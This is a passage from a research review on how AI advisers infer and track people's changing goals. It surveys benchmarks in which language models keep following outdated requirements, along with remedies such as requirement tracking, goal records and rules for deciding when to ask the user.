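*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. In its simplest example, a person chooses between two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana. If one button usually produces an apple and the other usually produces a banana, an observer can infer the preference of someone who knows this from the button she presses. If each button produces either fruit half the time, the observer can infer nothing from her choice. The observer can learn more from someone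 who doesn't know these odds. Her first press is uninformative, but if it produces an apple, whether she presses the same button again or tries the other one is evidence of which fruit she prefers.

To use this information, their algorithm simulates a learner for each possible reward function. It gives every simulated learner the same experiences the person has had and checks which one now behaves most like her. The researchers designed an environment where a skilled person's behaviour could not reveal which of four reward functions was the right one, but the algorithm could identify it by watching a learner.

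Another experiment used a grid world with 25 possible reward functions. Learners were more informative than skilled agents when both chose erratically (β = 2). When both chose more reliably (β = 10), the skilled agents were more informative, because demonstrating the best route is then strong evidence of what the agent wants.

When the observer mistook a learner for a skilled agent, or a skilled agent for a learner, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. Errors were worst in the early attempts. Getting the details of the learning process wrong mattered much less. For one kind of learner, the observer still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings it might assume.

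Modelling a person's learning helps if she is new to the task, particularly if outcomes are uncertain and her choices erratic, but it hurts if she already knows the task well. An adviser might use information about her experience to decide whether to model her learning, or let her practise before it draws conclusions. However, all the demonstrators were simulated and followed simple learning rules that real people may not follow.

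Giles and Chan also kept the reward fixed, so their experiments don't cover people whose priorities change while they are learning. Jha and colleagues do nearly the opposite, describing the change in behaviour of the mice learning a maze as a change in the animals' internal rewards. Either account may fit a given record of behaviour, but an adviser would act differently on each.

### Whole recordings and live tracking

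Most of these methods analyse complete recordings, which makes the problem easier because the person's later actions show whether an odd action was the start of a change or a brief lapse. Working from recordings also allows much more data. PRISM learned from about 119,000 mouse steps, while an adviser in the rescue mission sees only about a thousand actions by one player and has to give advice before the player has finished.

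Sheng and colleagues state that PRISM works only offline. They suggest adding a model of how one intention follows another, which would let it update step by step. In early trials, such a version scored about as well but produced reward maps that were harder to interpret. A sensible compromise might be to learn the possible reward functions from many people's recordings, then use a switching filter to track which one applies to the current user.

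A few studies have estimated in real time how much weight people give each objective. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 12 engineering students complete three search missions of 40 sites each. The adviser started by treating every possible weight on health as equally likely and updated these probabilities after each choice.

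The update has to account for the adviser's influence. In their model, a person follows the recommendation with a probability equal to her trust in the adviser, and otherwise makes a softmax choice of her own. Suppose the adviser recommends the robot at a site with a 50% chance of a threat, and her trust is 0.8. Without the recommendation, she would use the robot 27% of the time if her weight on health is 0.6 and 78% of the time if it is 0.75. With it, those rates rise to 85% and 96%, so her acceptance is only weak evidence about the weight. In this example, one refusal is stronger evidence than ten acceptances, because she can refuse only when she makes her own choice.

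Students trusted the adviser most, and agreed with it most often, when it learned their weights and based its recommendations on them. A version that learned their weights but still used its own to make recommendations did worse, so the benefit came from acting on the estimate. In their later study, Bhat and colleagues found that adapting helped when the adviser didn't start with a good guess at the person's weights.

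In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), participants pushed a robot arm to correct it when it carried a cup too close to them or over a laptop. Compared with a standard controller, a robot that learned its objectives from these pushes did the task better and took people less time and effort to correct. A push is unusually good evidence because it shows that the robot's current weights on its objectives are wrong and in which direction.

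In both cases, the adviser or robot at first did not know the weights or had them wrong, and the researchers treated those weights as fixed. Bhat and colleagues' method does not allow for the weights to change during the mission, so if a searcher became cautious at site 30, their later choices would have to outweigh the evidence from the first 29 sites.

*PREFER* (2026) tracks a user's priorities as they change, but the user is simulated. Its system chooses which points from product reviews to include in a summary, and the user's interest moved gradually from one aspect of the product to another. Two versions of the system followed this shift with a delay. The version that chose points partly at random recovered better, probably because it kept including material on aspects the user hadn't cared about before. An assistant that offers only what fits its current estimate of a person's priorities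 may never give her the chance to show that they have changed.

Other recent work still treats estimating changing priorities as an open problem. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) notes that standard methods for balancing several objectives fail when the weights shift during use, and suggests inferring new weights from a few corrections. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) learns each user's weights partly by asking about them, but assumes the weights never change.

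## Keeping track of goals stated in conversation

Sometimes people tell an adviser that their goals have changed, so the adviser shouldn't need to infer the change from their actions. Even then, advisers built on language models often keep serving the old goal.

A language model writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far. If a planner asks for a transfer to the north hospital and later changes it to the south, both requests stay in the text, along with anything the assistant worked out for the north transfer. Each time it answers, the model has to determine what still applies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in programming. A user corrects a wrong assumption three messages later, but the assistant's plan, choice of files and half-written code are still based on it.

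### One plan, four messages

Suppose a planner has to move 24 patients out of a damaged hospital with three vans that each hold two. The van crews go off shift in three hours. Her requirements change over four messages.

| Message | Requirements now in force | What follows from them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets the task | North hospital, 40 minutes per round trip | 4 trips per van, 160 minutes |
| 2. Adds a requirement | North hospital; a nurse in every van, who takes one patient's place | 8 trips per van, 320 minutes, so she must call in a relief crew |
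| 3. Replaces a requirement | South hospital, 30 minutes per round trip; a nurse in every van | 8 trips per van, 240 minutes, so she still needs the relief crew |
| 4. Withdraws a requirement | South hospital, 30 minutes per round trip | 4 trips per van, 120 minutes, within the shift |

If she now asks for the plan, the right answer is 120 minutes with the current crews. An assistant that still allows for the nurse will answer 240 minutes, and one that still uses the north hospital's travel time will answer 160.

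The relief crew is easier to miss because the planner never asked for one. The assistant recommended it after the second message because of the nurse. When the planner withdraws the nurse, the reason for the recommendation disappears, but the recommendation stays in the text. An assistant could get the time right and still advise her to call in a crew she doesn't need.

### How much accuracy models lose

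In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, IntentFlux, to measure this failure. They started from tasks that already had a grading method: writing code, school maths, database queries, describing tables, summarising documents and calling software tools. They broke each task into short goals in plain language, then wrote a conversation in which a simulated user adds, deletes or replaces goals. The user's goals at the end of every conversation match the original task's requirements, so the original grader can mark the answer.

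The conversations contain two kinds of outdated information. A *variant* is a value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A *decoy* is an extra requirement that the user later withdraws, like the nurse. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade.

An easy conversation could have up to one variant per goal and one decoy, a medium one up to three of each, and a hard one up to five. The actual numbers were lower, averaging 2.2 variants and 2.5 decoys in the hard conversations of a larger trial. At the end, the user asked for the answer without restating the requirements. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the user. In a check of 100 of its messages, 96% expressed the planned change faithfully.

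The researchers tested eight models on 125 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each model got completely right.

| Model | Final requirements in one message | Easy | Medium | Hard | Loss, one message to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 | 0.384 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 | 0.368 |
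| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 | 0.344 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 | 0.360 |

These figures understate how well the models do when nothing changes. The 125 tasks include 42 that involve describing tables or summarising documents, where a perfect score is almost impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash got none of those completely right in either condition. On the other 83 tasks, it got 79 right from a single message and 33 after a hard conversation.

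Models made other mistakes besides obeying withdrawn requirements. When the researchers read the answers, they found that models often correctly left out deleted goals. In the tool tasks, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place, as if the assistant had entered the south hospital's 30 minutes as the length of the shift.

### Length, scattered details or changes of mind

Hard conversations were also much longer than easy ones, averaging 37 turns against 13 in the larger trial. To measure how much of the loss came from length, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B conversations with the same number of turns and a similar amount of text, but with all the requirements in the first message and only confirmations after it. With partial credit, the model averaged 0.734 in these conversations, compared with 0.778 from a single message and 0.469 when the requirements changed. Length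 therefore accounts for about a seventh of the loss overall. In maths it accounts for all of it, since the model scored 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation and 0.952 from a single message.

The remaining gap of 0.265 combines the effect of changes of mind with the effect of spreading requirements across the conversation. The control stated every requirement at the start, while the conversations with changes also revealed requirements gradually, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the gap the changes caused.

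*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) separated these effects by testing eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks. In one example, a user buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then either confirms the change or drops the idea.

| How the user states the task | In one message | Over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 91.7% | 55.4% |
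| With two clarifications that change nothing | not tested | 51.0% |
| With a change proposed and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| With a change proposed and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Scattering the details lowered accuracy far more than changing them did. A rejected proposal lowered it by another 8 points, but harmless clarifications alone lowered it by more than 4. Scattered details may therefore explain much of the loss in IntentFlux too, although its hard conversations contain several changes and the conversations here contain only one.

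The single-message results are better evidence that an outdated goal itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy still falls by 7.5 points in these tests, even though the text is short and the user has rejected the change. Newer models also lose accuracy, but some handle outdated goals well. Claude Sonnet 5 lost about 6 points on maths and 2 or fewer on the other tasks.

Models' accuracy also depends on how the user's goal changes. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested GPT 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Their simulated user could reveal a detail, revise one, or switch to a related task that kept some of the earlier details. After two changes of each kind, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths fell from 99% to 80.5%. It was 87.5% after two switches alone and 97% after two revisions alone. Adding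 turns that only repeated earlier messages made no real difference to GPT 5.1's accuracy.

Recent models can therefore usually correct a single value. They have more trouble when a person takes up a new working goal and only some of the old details carry over. The Yale cooking algorithm addresses this problem by sorting past actions. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. Its answers were 96% accurate with two revisions and 82% accurate with two switches.

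On software tasks, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. The test's limits probably explain this more than the changing goals do, because several models ran out of tool calls. GPT 5.5 fell only from 86% to 80%.

### Old goals on the screen

An assistant that takes actions can also leave an outdated goal in place outside the conversation, in a web form or a half-written program. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent comparing walking and driving times to a university. Partway through, the user specifies a different starting point. The agent acknowledges the change but leaves the old starting point in the form, then reports the times for the wrong journey. A successful agent edits the form and has the website recalculate the route.

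InterruptBench has 165 web tasks in which the user interrupts to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. The models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, along with Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 3. After an added requirement, success ranged from about 23% for Mistral to 55% for Opus, and most successes came within ten actions. In the comparison runs, the models never received the update, so the results show that models use late information, but not how much they lose by receiving it late.

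Acknowledging a new goal is also weak evidence that an agent has adopted it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man et al., 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks in banking, air travel and retail. For example, a customer might check recent transactions and then decide to dispute one. The researchers counted a goal shift as "recovered" if the agent acknowledged the new goal and didn't hand the customer over to a human. On their new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. But Claude scored higher on the tasks as a whole, with 69.9% to GPT-4o's 59.5%.

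Those three models are old, but much newer ones show a similar gap between responding and succeeding. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 181 web tasks with changing requirements. The models took a suitable next step after roughly two thirds of the changes. Even when they did, their final work met only 59% to 72% of the requirements involved, depending on the model. They fully completed 28% to 43% of the tasks.

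The changes don't cause all of that, since the tasks are hard even without them. On 30 tasks, the researchers compared adding requirements along the way with stating them all at the start. Adding them along the way improved the score in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. These tasks only added requirements, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a user replaces one.

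Updating one goal can also cause an assistant to fail at others that haven't changed. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents delivered newly requested behaviour on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, but 11.4% of the requirements that had already passed their checks failed a later check. An adviser that revises the evacuation plan for the south hospital might similarly lose track of when the crews go off shift.

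### Rewriting the requirements before each answer

One remedy is to work out which requirements are current before trying to answer. Zhang, Cao and colleagues built a system called StateForge that does this in four steps:

1. After each user message, a language model acting as a *tracker* updates a list of current requirements.
2. The list separates what the user stated from what the assistant concluded. When a requirement goes, the conclusions that rest on it go too.
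3. The system inserts the list between the old conversation and the new message, so the answering model reads it just before replying.
4. A final check compares the answer with the format the user asked for, and can make the model try again.

In the evacuation example, after the second message, the assistant lists "a nurse in every van" as a requirement, and "320 minutes" and "call in a relief crew" as conclusions. The third message changes the hospital and its travel time. The assistant removes both conclusions because they depended on the 40-minute trip, and can then work out that the new total of 240 minutes still requires a relief crew. The fourth message drops the nurse requirement, so the assistant also removes the conclusion that a relief crew is needed. When the planner asks for the plan, the assistant reads a list with 24 patients, three vans with two places each, the south hospital,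 30 minutes per round trip and three hours left in the shift. The evacuation now needs four trips, which take 120 minutes and fit within the shift.

The researchers tested StateForge on medium conversations with Qwen3.5-122B.

| What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.367 |
| A running summary of older messages | 0.354 |
| A compacted version of the conversation | 0.392 |
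| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final requirements in one message | 0.778 |

Shortening the conversation helped little because a summary can keep an old requirement alongside its replacement. It can also keep the assistant's suggestion to "call in a relief crew", which seems sensible to anyone who doesn't know why the assistant made it.

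StateForge recovered about a quarter of the 0.411 points lost. The tracker's mistakes account for another fifth, but more than half of the loss remains even when the list of requirements is exactly right. This is probably because the list is added to the old conversation instead of replacing it. The model still reads about the north hospital, the nurse and its own advice on the relief crew, and has to ignore all of it. Tack and colleagues found the same limit when they restated the full, correct request at every turn. On database questions after task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored from a single message.

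A model that answers from the list alone, with the old conversation deleted, can't catch the tracker's mistakes. If the tracker made none, this would be much like receiving the final requirements in one message. Deleting the conversation also throws away useful work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared several ways for a web agent to handle a change, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| After each change, the agent | Score | Actions |
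|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 0.647 | 50.3 |
| Rewrites its instructions | 0.718 | 44.9 |
| Rewrites its instructions and clears its history | 0.663 | 52.8 |
| Rewrites its instructions, clears its history and resets the browser | 0.525 | 61.5 |

The best approach was to rewrite the goal and keep the work. This result comes from only one model on a subset of the tasks, and a web agent's history probably contains more that is worth keeping than a chat about a maths problem does. *GitHarness* (2026) saves successive versions of the work, as programmers do with their code, and returns to one that is compatible with the current requirements, to avoid having to choose between keeping everything and starting again.

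StateForge's dependency tracking may not be what helps. In a second run, the researchers compared StateForge with plain recaps of the conversation that used the same number of model calls. StateForge scored 0.428 and the better recap scored 0.441, a difference well within the noise. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from restating the current requirements, in any form, just before the answer.

A wrong list of goals placed right before the answer is probably worse than no list. With a tracker of only 2 billion parameters, the score dropped to 0.156, far below the model's score in the earlier run with no tracker. A tracker of 9 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 122 billion, so producing a good list doesn't require the largest model.

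The person can also restate the requirements. On 100 tasks where the agent used live tools, changing requirements lowered the average score from 0.697 to 0.594. When the simulated user repeated the final requirements at the end, the average was 0.720. An adviser might get the same benefit by reading its list back to the planner and letting her correct it, which takes her a few seconds.

### Keeping several possible goals open

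StateForge keeps a single list, so it can store only one interpretation of the planner's words, even when they are ambiguous. Another approach keeps several interpretations and an estimate of how likely each one is.

This approach comes from *assistance games*, models in which an assistant tries to serve a person's reward function without knowing what it is. In the usual version, the person has one fixed goal from a known set, and the assistant weighs the burden of asking questions against the risk of helping with the wrong thing. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed goal with a set of goals in plain language that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. They call this an *open-universe assistance game*. The reward is the number of current goals that the outcome satisfies.

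GOOD is a system that tracks a person's goals as they change during a conversation. For example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to "vanilla cake for 12", and adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. Nobody could list every such goal in advance, so GOOD can't calculate exactly how likely each one is and uses a language model to approximate this. The model proposes sets of goals that fit the latest exchange, including goals the shopper has only implied. It removes sets that have become unlikely or that the assistant has already achieved, and ranks the rest. The assistant then acts on the most likely sets or asks about the doubtful ones.

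One version of GOOD ranks the sets in a tournament. The language model judges which of two sets is likelier given the conversation. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets a win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a loss. With α win points and β loss points, the system estimates a set's true win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Its mean is

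$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Suppose "vanilla cake for 12, no dairy" has 6 win points and 2 loss points, giving it a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.14. With 18 win points and 6 loss points, the mean is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 0.09. GOOD treats a set as likely only if its mean is high enough and its variance low enough, so the same share of wins can justify asking a question early on and making a purchase later.

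A win rate depends on the other guesses, so it isn't equivalent to the belief in a switching filter. A mediocre guess can win nearly every comparison if the others are absurd. In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the tournament picked the right goal every time when that goal was among 20 candidates, while asking the model directly for the most likely one succeeded about 60% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the tournament was right only 33% of the time, no better than methods without goal tracking. So the hard part is coming up with the right goal, which is also a weakness of filters with a fixed list.

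The researchers tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each area, at least one version matched or beat assistants that relied on the full conversation or a summary, at a somewhat higher cost per exchange. This comparison favors GOOD because it counts the method's best version in each area. Language models played the users and judged most of the results. Each simulated user followed a set profile, so the tests mainly show how well GOOD uncovers preferences a person already has, and are weaker evidence of how it would handle a planner who changes hospitals.

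### A record that both sides can edit

StateForge and GOOD maintain their lists without the user's help. Several researchers suggest showing the list to the user and letting her change it. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat program that extracts the user's goals from her messages, merges those that overlap or conflict, and shows how well each reply addresses them. Twenty people did a writing task with either this program or an ordinary chat. Those who saw the goal display spent less time and effort on reaching their goals and tried new ways of wording requests when the model misunderstood them. The study was small, and a writing task gives people time to look at the goal display.

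Tankelevitch and Rintel (2026), in *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed commercial work tools and found that the tools help people track goals but not formulate them. They argue that the tools should give goals their own place, separate from the documents and tasks that serve them.

Molinaro and colleagues propose a detailed goal record. Each entry has up to seven fields: what outcome the person wants, who is responsible, who else is involved, when, where, why and how. "Why" links a goal to the larger one it serves, and "how" links it to the steps beneath it. The record also stores whether a goal is active, complete or abandoned, how it has changed, and whether the person stated it or the system inferred it.

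For the evacuation, such a record would list the nurse as a requirement the planner had added and then withdrawn, and the relief crew as the assistant's own suggestion. The planner could then see that the reason for the suggestion no longer applied. Recording why each requirement was added might help even more. If the nurse was there because two patients need constant monitoring, withdrawing her raises a question about their care that a bare list of requirements would not prompt.

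Molinaro and colleagues note that even an accurate record of someone's goals can quickly become obsolete, and that asking people to approve every change would burden them. If a rescuer in the Minecraft rescue mission spent five seconds confirming each of 30 changes, she would lose 150 seconds, as long as it takes to treat all ten critical victims. A sensible system would ask her only about changes that affect its advice and record the rest itself, marking them as inferred.

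Letting the system write all the goals would save more time, but people may care less about the result. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals that were equally relevant and better worded. They also warn that a lasting record of what workers are trying to do could help employers monitor them, and suggest limiting who can see it.

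Even with an accurate record of a person's current requirements, a model can still follow the old ones and give bad advice. The record also stays accurate only if someone notices when a goal changes. If the person doesn't mention a change, the record may still hold the old goal, and the model has more reason to trust it because the person once approved it.

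## When to ask people whether their goal has changed

When an AI assistant suspects that someone has changed her goal without saying so, it can ask her or wait for her actions to show the change. Her answer is usually better evidence than any single action, but answering takes time and attention, and a medic holding pressure on a wound has little of either.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an adviser is 70% sure that a medic still has her old goal. Advice that suits her current goal is worth 10 to her, advice that doesn't is worth nothing, and having to answer a question subtracts 2. If the adviser guesses that she still has her old goal, its advice is worth 7 on average. If it asks and she answers truthfully, the result is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so it should ask. At 80% the two options are equal, and above that it should guess.

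More generally, let *p* be the probability of the likeliest goal, *V* how much better right advice is than wrong advice, and *c* the cost of a question. The adviser should ask if

$$(1-p)\,V > c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < 1-\frac{c}{V}.$$

The left side of the first inequality is the chance that a guess would be wrong, multiplied by what the mistake would cost.

| Situation | Right advice is better by | Cost of a question | Ask if less than |
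|---|---|---|---|
| Planning before anyone is hurt | 10 | 0.5 | 95% sure |
| The example above | 10 | 2 | 80% sure |
| The medic has her hands full | 10 | 4 | 60% sure |
| Her hands are full, but wrong advice could lose a patient | 40 | 4 | 90% sure |
| The same advice suits both goals fairly well | 4 | 2 | 50% sure |

In the last row, an adviser choosing between two goals should never ask, because it is always at least 50% sure of one of them. A fixed confidence threshold, like the one GOOD uses to decide between asking and acting, can't be right for all five rows.

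The formula assumes that the person answers. If the medic ignores half of all questions, the adviser loses as much by asking but gains only half as much on average. The threshold then drops from 80% to 60%. When the adviser is 70% sure, for example, asking is worth 6.5 on average and guessing is worth 7. Wrong answers also lower the threshold. If her answers match her real goal only 90% of the time, perhaps because she misheard, asking is worth 7 and the threshold drops to 70%.

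The adviser may also be able to learn the answer by watching her next actions. In the corridor example, each step was four times as likely under the goal it served as under the other. An adviser that is 70% sure will guess right 80% of the time after watching one more step, which is as good as asking, and 86% of the time after two, which is better. Waiting is therefore best when the delay does no harm and her next actions will show which goal she has.

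If her actions suit both goals, watching her doesn't help the adviser tell which one she has, and the adviser grows less sure as time passes. After ten steps east, the switching filter with a 5% chance of change per step gave the likelier goal a probability of 98.3%. If the next steps fit both goals equally well, that probability drops below 80% at the fifth. But the same advice suits both goals on that stretch, so the adviser can wait to ask until just before the routes divide.

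### Asking against the clock

Time pressure makes a question more expensive, but it can also raise the price of a mistake, so it doesn't always favour guessing.

In minute 6 of the rescue mission, the adviser that was still following "critical first" sent the rescuer on a walk that wasted a minute, in which she could have earned 30 points. If asking her had taken five seconds, she would have lost 2.9 points, at the rate of 0.57 points a second for ordinary victims 10 seconds apart. That is about a tenth of the 30 points, so the adviser should have asked unless it was at least 90% sure of her goal.

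The result is different just before the deadline. At minute 4, a rescuer who is 40 seconds from a critical victim needs 55 seconds to reach and treat that victim, and has 60. She can still just make it if she stops for a five-second question. Ten seconds later, she will be too late unless she has already set off. If a rescuer has only a second or two to spare, stopping to answer means she can't save the critical victim. Her answer is then useless if she wanted to save that victim, and if she preferred the ordinary ones, the adviser could have sent her to them without asking. So at that point a question is worse than a guess, however unsure the adviser is.

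An adviser that can anticipate a deadline should therefore ask well before it or not at all. It can also choose a moment when the question is less disruptive. For example, a rescuer can answer while walking down a hallway, but may have to stop treating a victim to reply.

### A benchmark with impatient users

In most tests of changing goals, the assistant can ask unlimited questions and the simulated user announces every change. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) removed both conditions in *Beyond Oracle Communication*. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, adapts existing tasks in online shopping and in retail and airline customer service.

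Each task starts with a request that leaves something out, states something false, or is vague. For example, one shopper wants black jeans for under $20 but asks for "options that fit my budget", so 25 products match the request instead of 14.

The user starts with 10 units of patience. A question uses 2 and a rejected proposal uses 4, while searching the shop or looking up an order uses none. If there isn't enough patience left for another question, the assistant has to submit its best attempt.

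The user's goal can also shift without her telling the assistant. She may add, drop or replace a requirement, or switch to a different task. Some shifts become possible when her patience falls to a set level, and each of these has a 60% chance of happening. The assistant's questions can cause other shifts. In one shopping conversation, the assistant asks a customer what she means by "natural hair" and how much she can spend on hair extensions. She answers both, then decides that she also wants quality materials but doesn't say so.

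A question can prompt a change only if both concern the same topic, and it can't make the user switch to a different task. Each such question also uses up a change that might otherwise have happened later, so asking more often doesn't increase the number of possible changes. The chance that a suitable question prompts a change is 20% for the "rational" user in the main tests and 80% for a "dependent" user, who relies on other people's guidance. Whether an assistant should accept a change that its own question caused is both an ethical and a technical issue.

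A user answers each question according to her goal at that moment, so her answer doesn't account for later changes. An assistant that asks once and then relies on the answer may be following an outdated goal by its next turn.

Several separate measures show where an assistant goes wrong:

- *Success* is the score of the final submission, judged against the user's goal at that point. Shopping tasks allow partial credit.
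- *Recovery* is the share of tasks in which the assistant learned every hidden requirement before it submitted.
- *Staleness* is the share of failures after a shift in which the submission would have been right for the old goal.
- *Aim* is the share of questions that concerned something the assistant still needed to know.

### How much asking helped

The main tests used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

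| Method | Shopping | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Asks whenever it seems unsure | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Weighs the cost of asking against the cost of acting | 53.2% | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| Keeps a list of requirements, checks proposals and learns from past tasks | 58.0% | 71.4% | 59.5% |

Asking helped far more in retail than in shopping, as the formula would predict. When a shopper refuses a product, the assistant loses some of the shopper's patience but nothing else. In retail, the assistant changes orders in the simulated system and may not be able to undo them. The gap between right and wrong advice is therefore wider, which makes asking more useful. If only patience mattered, guessing would be better than asking whenever the assistant was more than 50% sure, because a rejection uses up only twice as much patience as a question.

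CTA, the method in the third row, applies much the same rule as the calculation above, but it did slightly worse than simple asking in two of the three areas. In shopping, it uncovered all the hidden requirements in 48% of tasks, against 34% for simple asking, but it finished with less patience left (1.5 units against 2.4), so it probably had less room to recover from a refused purchase. Another method, which asked about the part of the request it expected to matter most to the decision, scored 45.6% in shopping, below the assistant that never asked. The calculation takes the adviser's confidence and the costs as given, but in practice the adviser has to estimate both, and the rule is only as good as those estimates.

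The last row shows a method that Zhang and colleagues assembled from existing ideas. Like StateForge, it revises a list of current requirements. It also checks each proposal against the list and, after each task, notes which kinds of question were useful. It did better than simple asking with most of the five models tested. In retail, for instance, GPT-5.5 scored 48.9% without questions, 68.8% with simple asking and 79.6% with this method.

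The researchers also ran the same tasks with goal shifts turned off, which shows how much of the benefit depends on changing goals. The figures below are gains over never asking, in percentage points.

| | Simple asking, fixed goal | Simple asking, shifting goal | Fullest method, fixed goal | Fullest method, shifting goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Retail | 13.5 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 21.6 |
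| Airline | 5.6 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 12.9 |

Asking questions helps more when goals can shift, in every area and for both methods. When the goal is fixed, the fullest method does almost no better than simple asking. Its list and checks seem to help mainly when something the user said earlier is no longer true.

Even so, goal shifts lowered every method's score. In retail, the most complete method learned all the hidden requirements in 83% of tasks when the goal was fixed, but in only 50% when it shifted.

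In the retail tasks, asking reduced how often the assistant ended on an outdated goal. Among all tasks with a shift that changed the right answer, this happened in about 44% when the assistant never asked, 32% with simple asking and 29% with the fullest method. Staleness still rose, from 66% to 72% and 74%, because it is the share of failures that ended on the outdated goal, and failures overall fell proportionally more. In the airline tasks, about 25% of tasks with such a shift ended on the outdated goal whatever the method, although with only 208 airline samples the results vary a lot between runs.

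With simple asking in shopping tasks, only 36% of questions were about something the assistant still needed to know. But raising that share doesn't guarantee a better result. When GPT-5.5 moved from simple asking to the fullest method in shopping tasks, its share rose from 69% to 76%, but it learned the full set of requirements less often and its score fell by about 3 points.

The type of user mattered about as much as the method. With simple asking in retail, success ranged from 41% with an "avoidant" user, who declines to answer half the time, to 77% with the dependent user. An adviser might start with a typical estimate of how much questions burden a person, then adjust it based on how the person responds to the first few.

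All these users are simulated. A program with fixed rules sets what they want, what they reveal and when they change their minds, and a language model only words their replies. The researchers chose how much patience each question uses up and how likely a goal is to shift, so the results are better evidence about which methods cope with silent shifts than about how often to question a real medic.

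### Misunderstandings in real use

To see whether such problems occur outside the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from ten weeks of a commercial AI agent's use. Each session had at least two user messages, because identifying a correction or change requires an earlier message to compare it with. Two language models from different families classified whether the later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request, and the researchers kept only the cases where the two classifications matched.

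Of the sessions they agreed on, 23.7% showed some misalignment between what the user wanted and what the agent had been told. That figure includes poor communication as well as goal shifts, so it doesn't measure how often people change their minds. The misaligned sessions included all four families of communication fault and all four kinds of goal shift in the benchmark.

These sessions also involved many more tool calls and received lower quality scores. Misalignment may have caused both, but difficult tasks could also lead to more corrections, more tool calls and lower scores. The count probably also misses some silent shifts, because the judges had no evidence of a change the user never mentioned.

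Programmers seem to work in a similar way. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions. They note that developers seldom specify everything at the start, and that what developers want changes as the work goes on.

### Asking only about what would change the plan

An adviser can ask fewer questions by skipping those whose answers wouldn't change its advice. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues do this in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* for one kind of unstated goal, a stage the person wants but doesn't mention because she thinks it is unavoidable.

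In one example, a tourist asks an AI guide for a route to an art museum. She would like to see the river and the city centre on the way, but she doesn't mention them because she believes every route crosses the river and goes through the centre. The guide knows about the metro and takes her underneath both.

The method works in four steps:

1. It considers the different beliefs the person might have about the task. For each, it finds the *bottlenecks*, the stages that every route to the goal would have to pass through. These are the stages she may want without having said so.
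2. It checks whether one plan can include all of them. If so, it follows that plan and asks nothing.
3. If not, it first asks about any stage that is impossible in reality. It can't know whether an acceptable plan exists until it has learned whether she needs that stage.
4. It then chooses further questions to keep the expected number as low as possible, and stops once it has a plan that works or knows that there isn't one.

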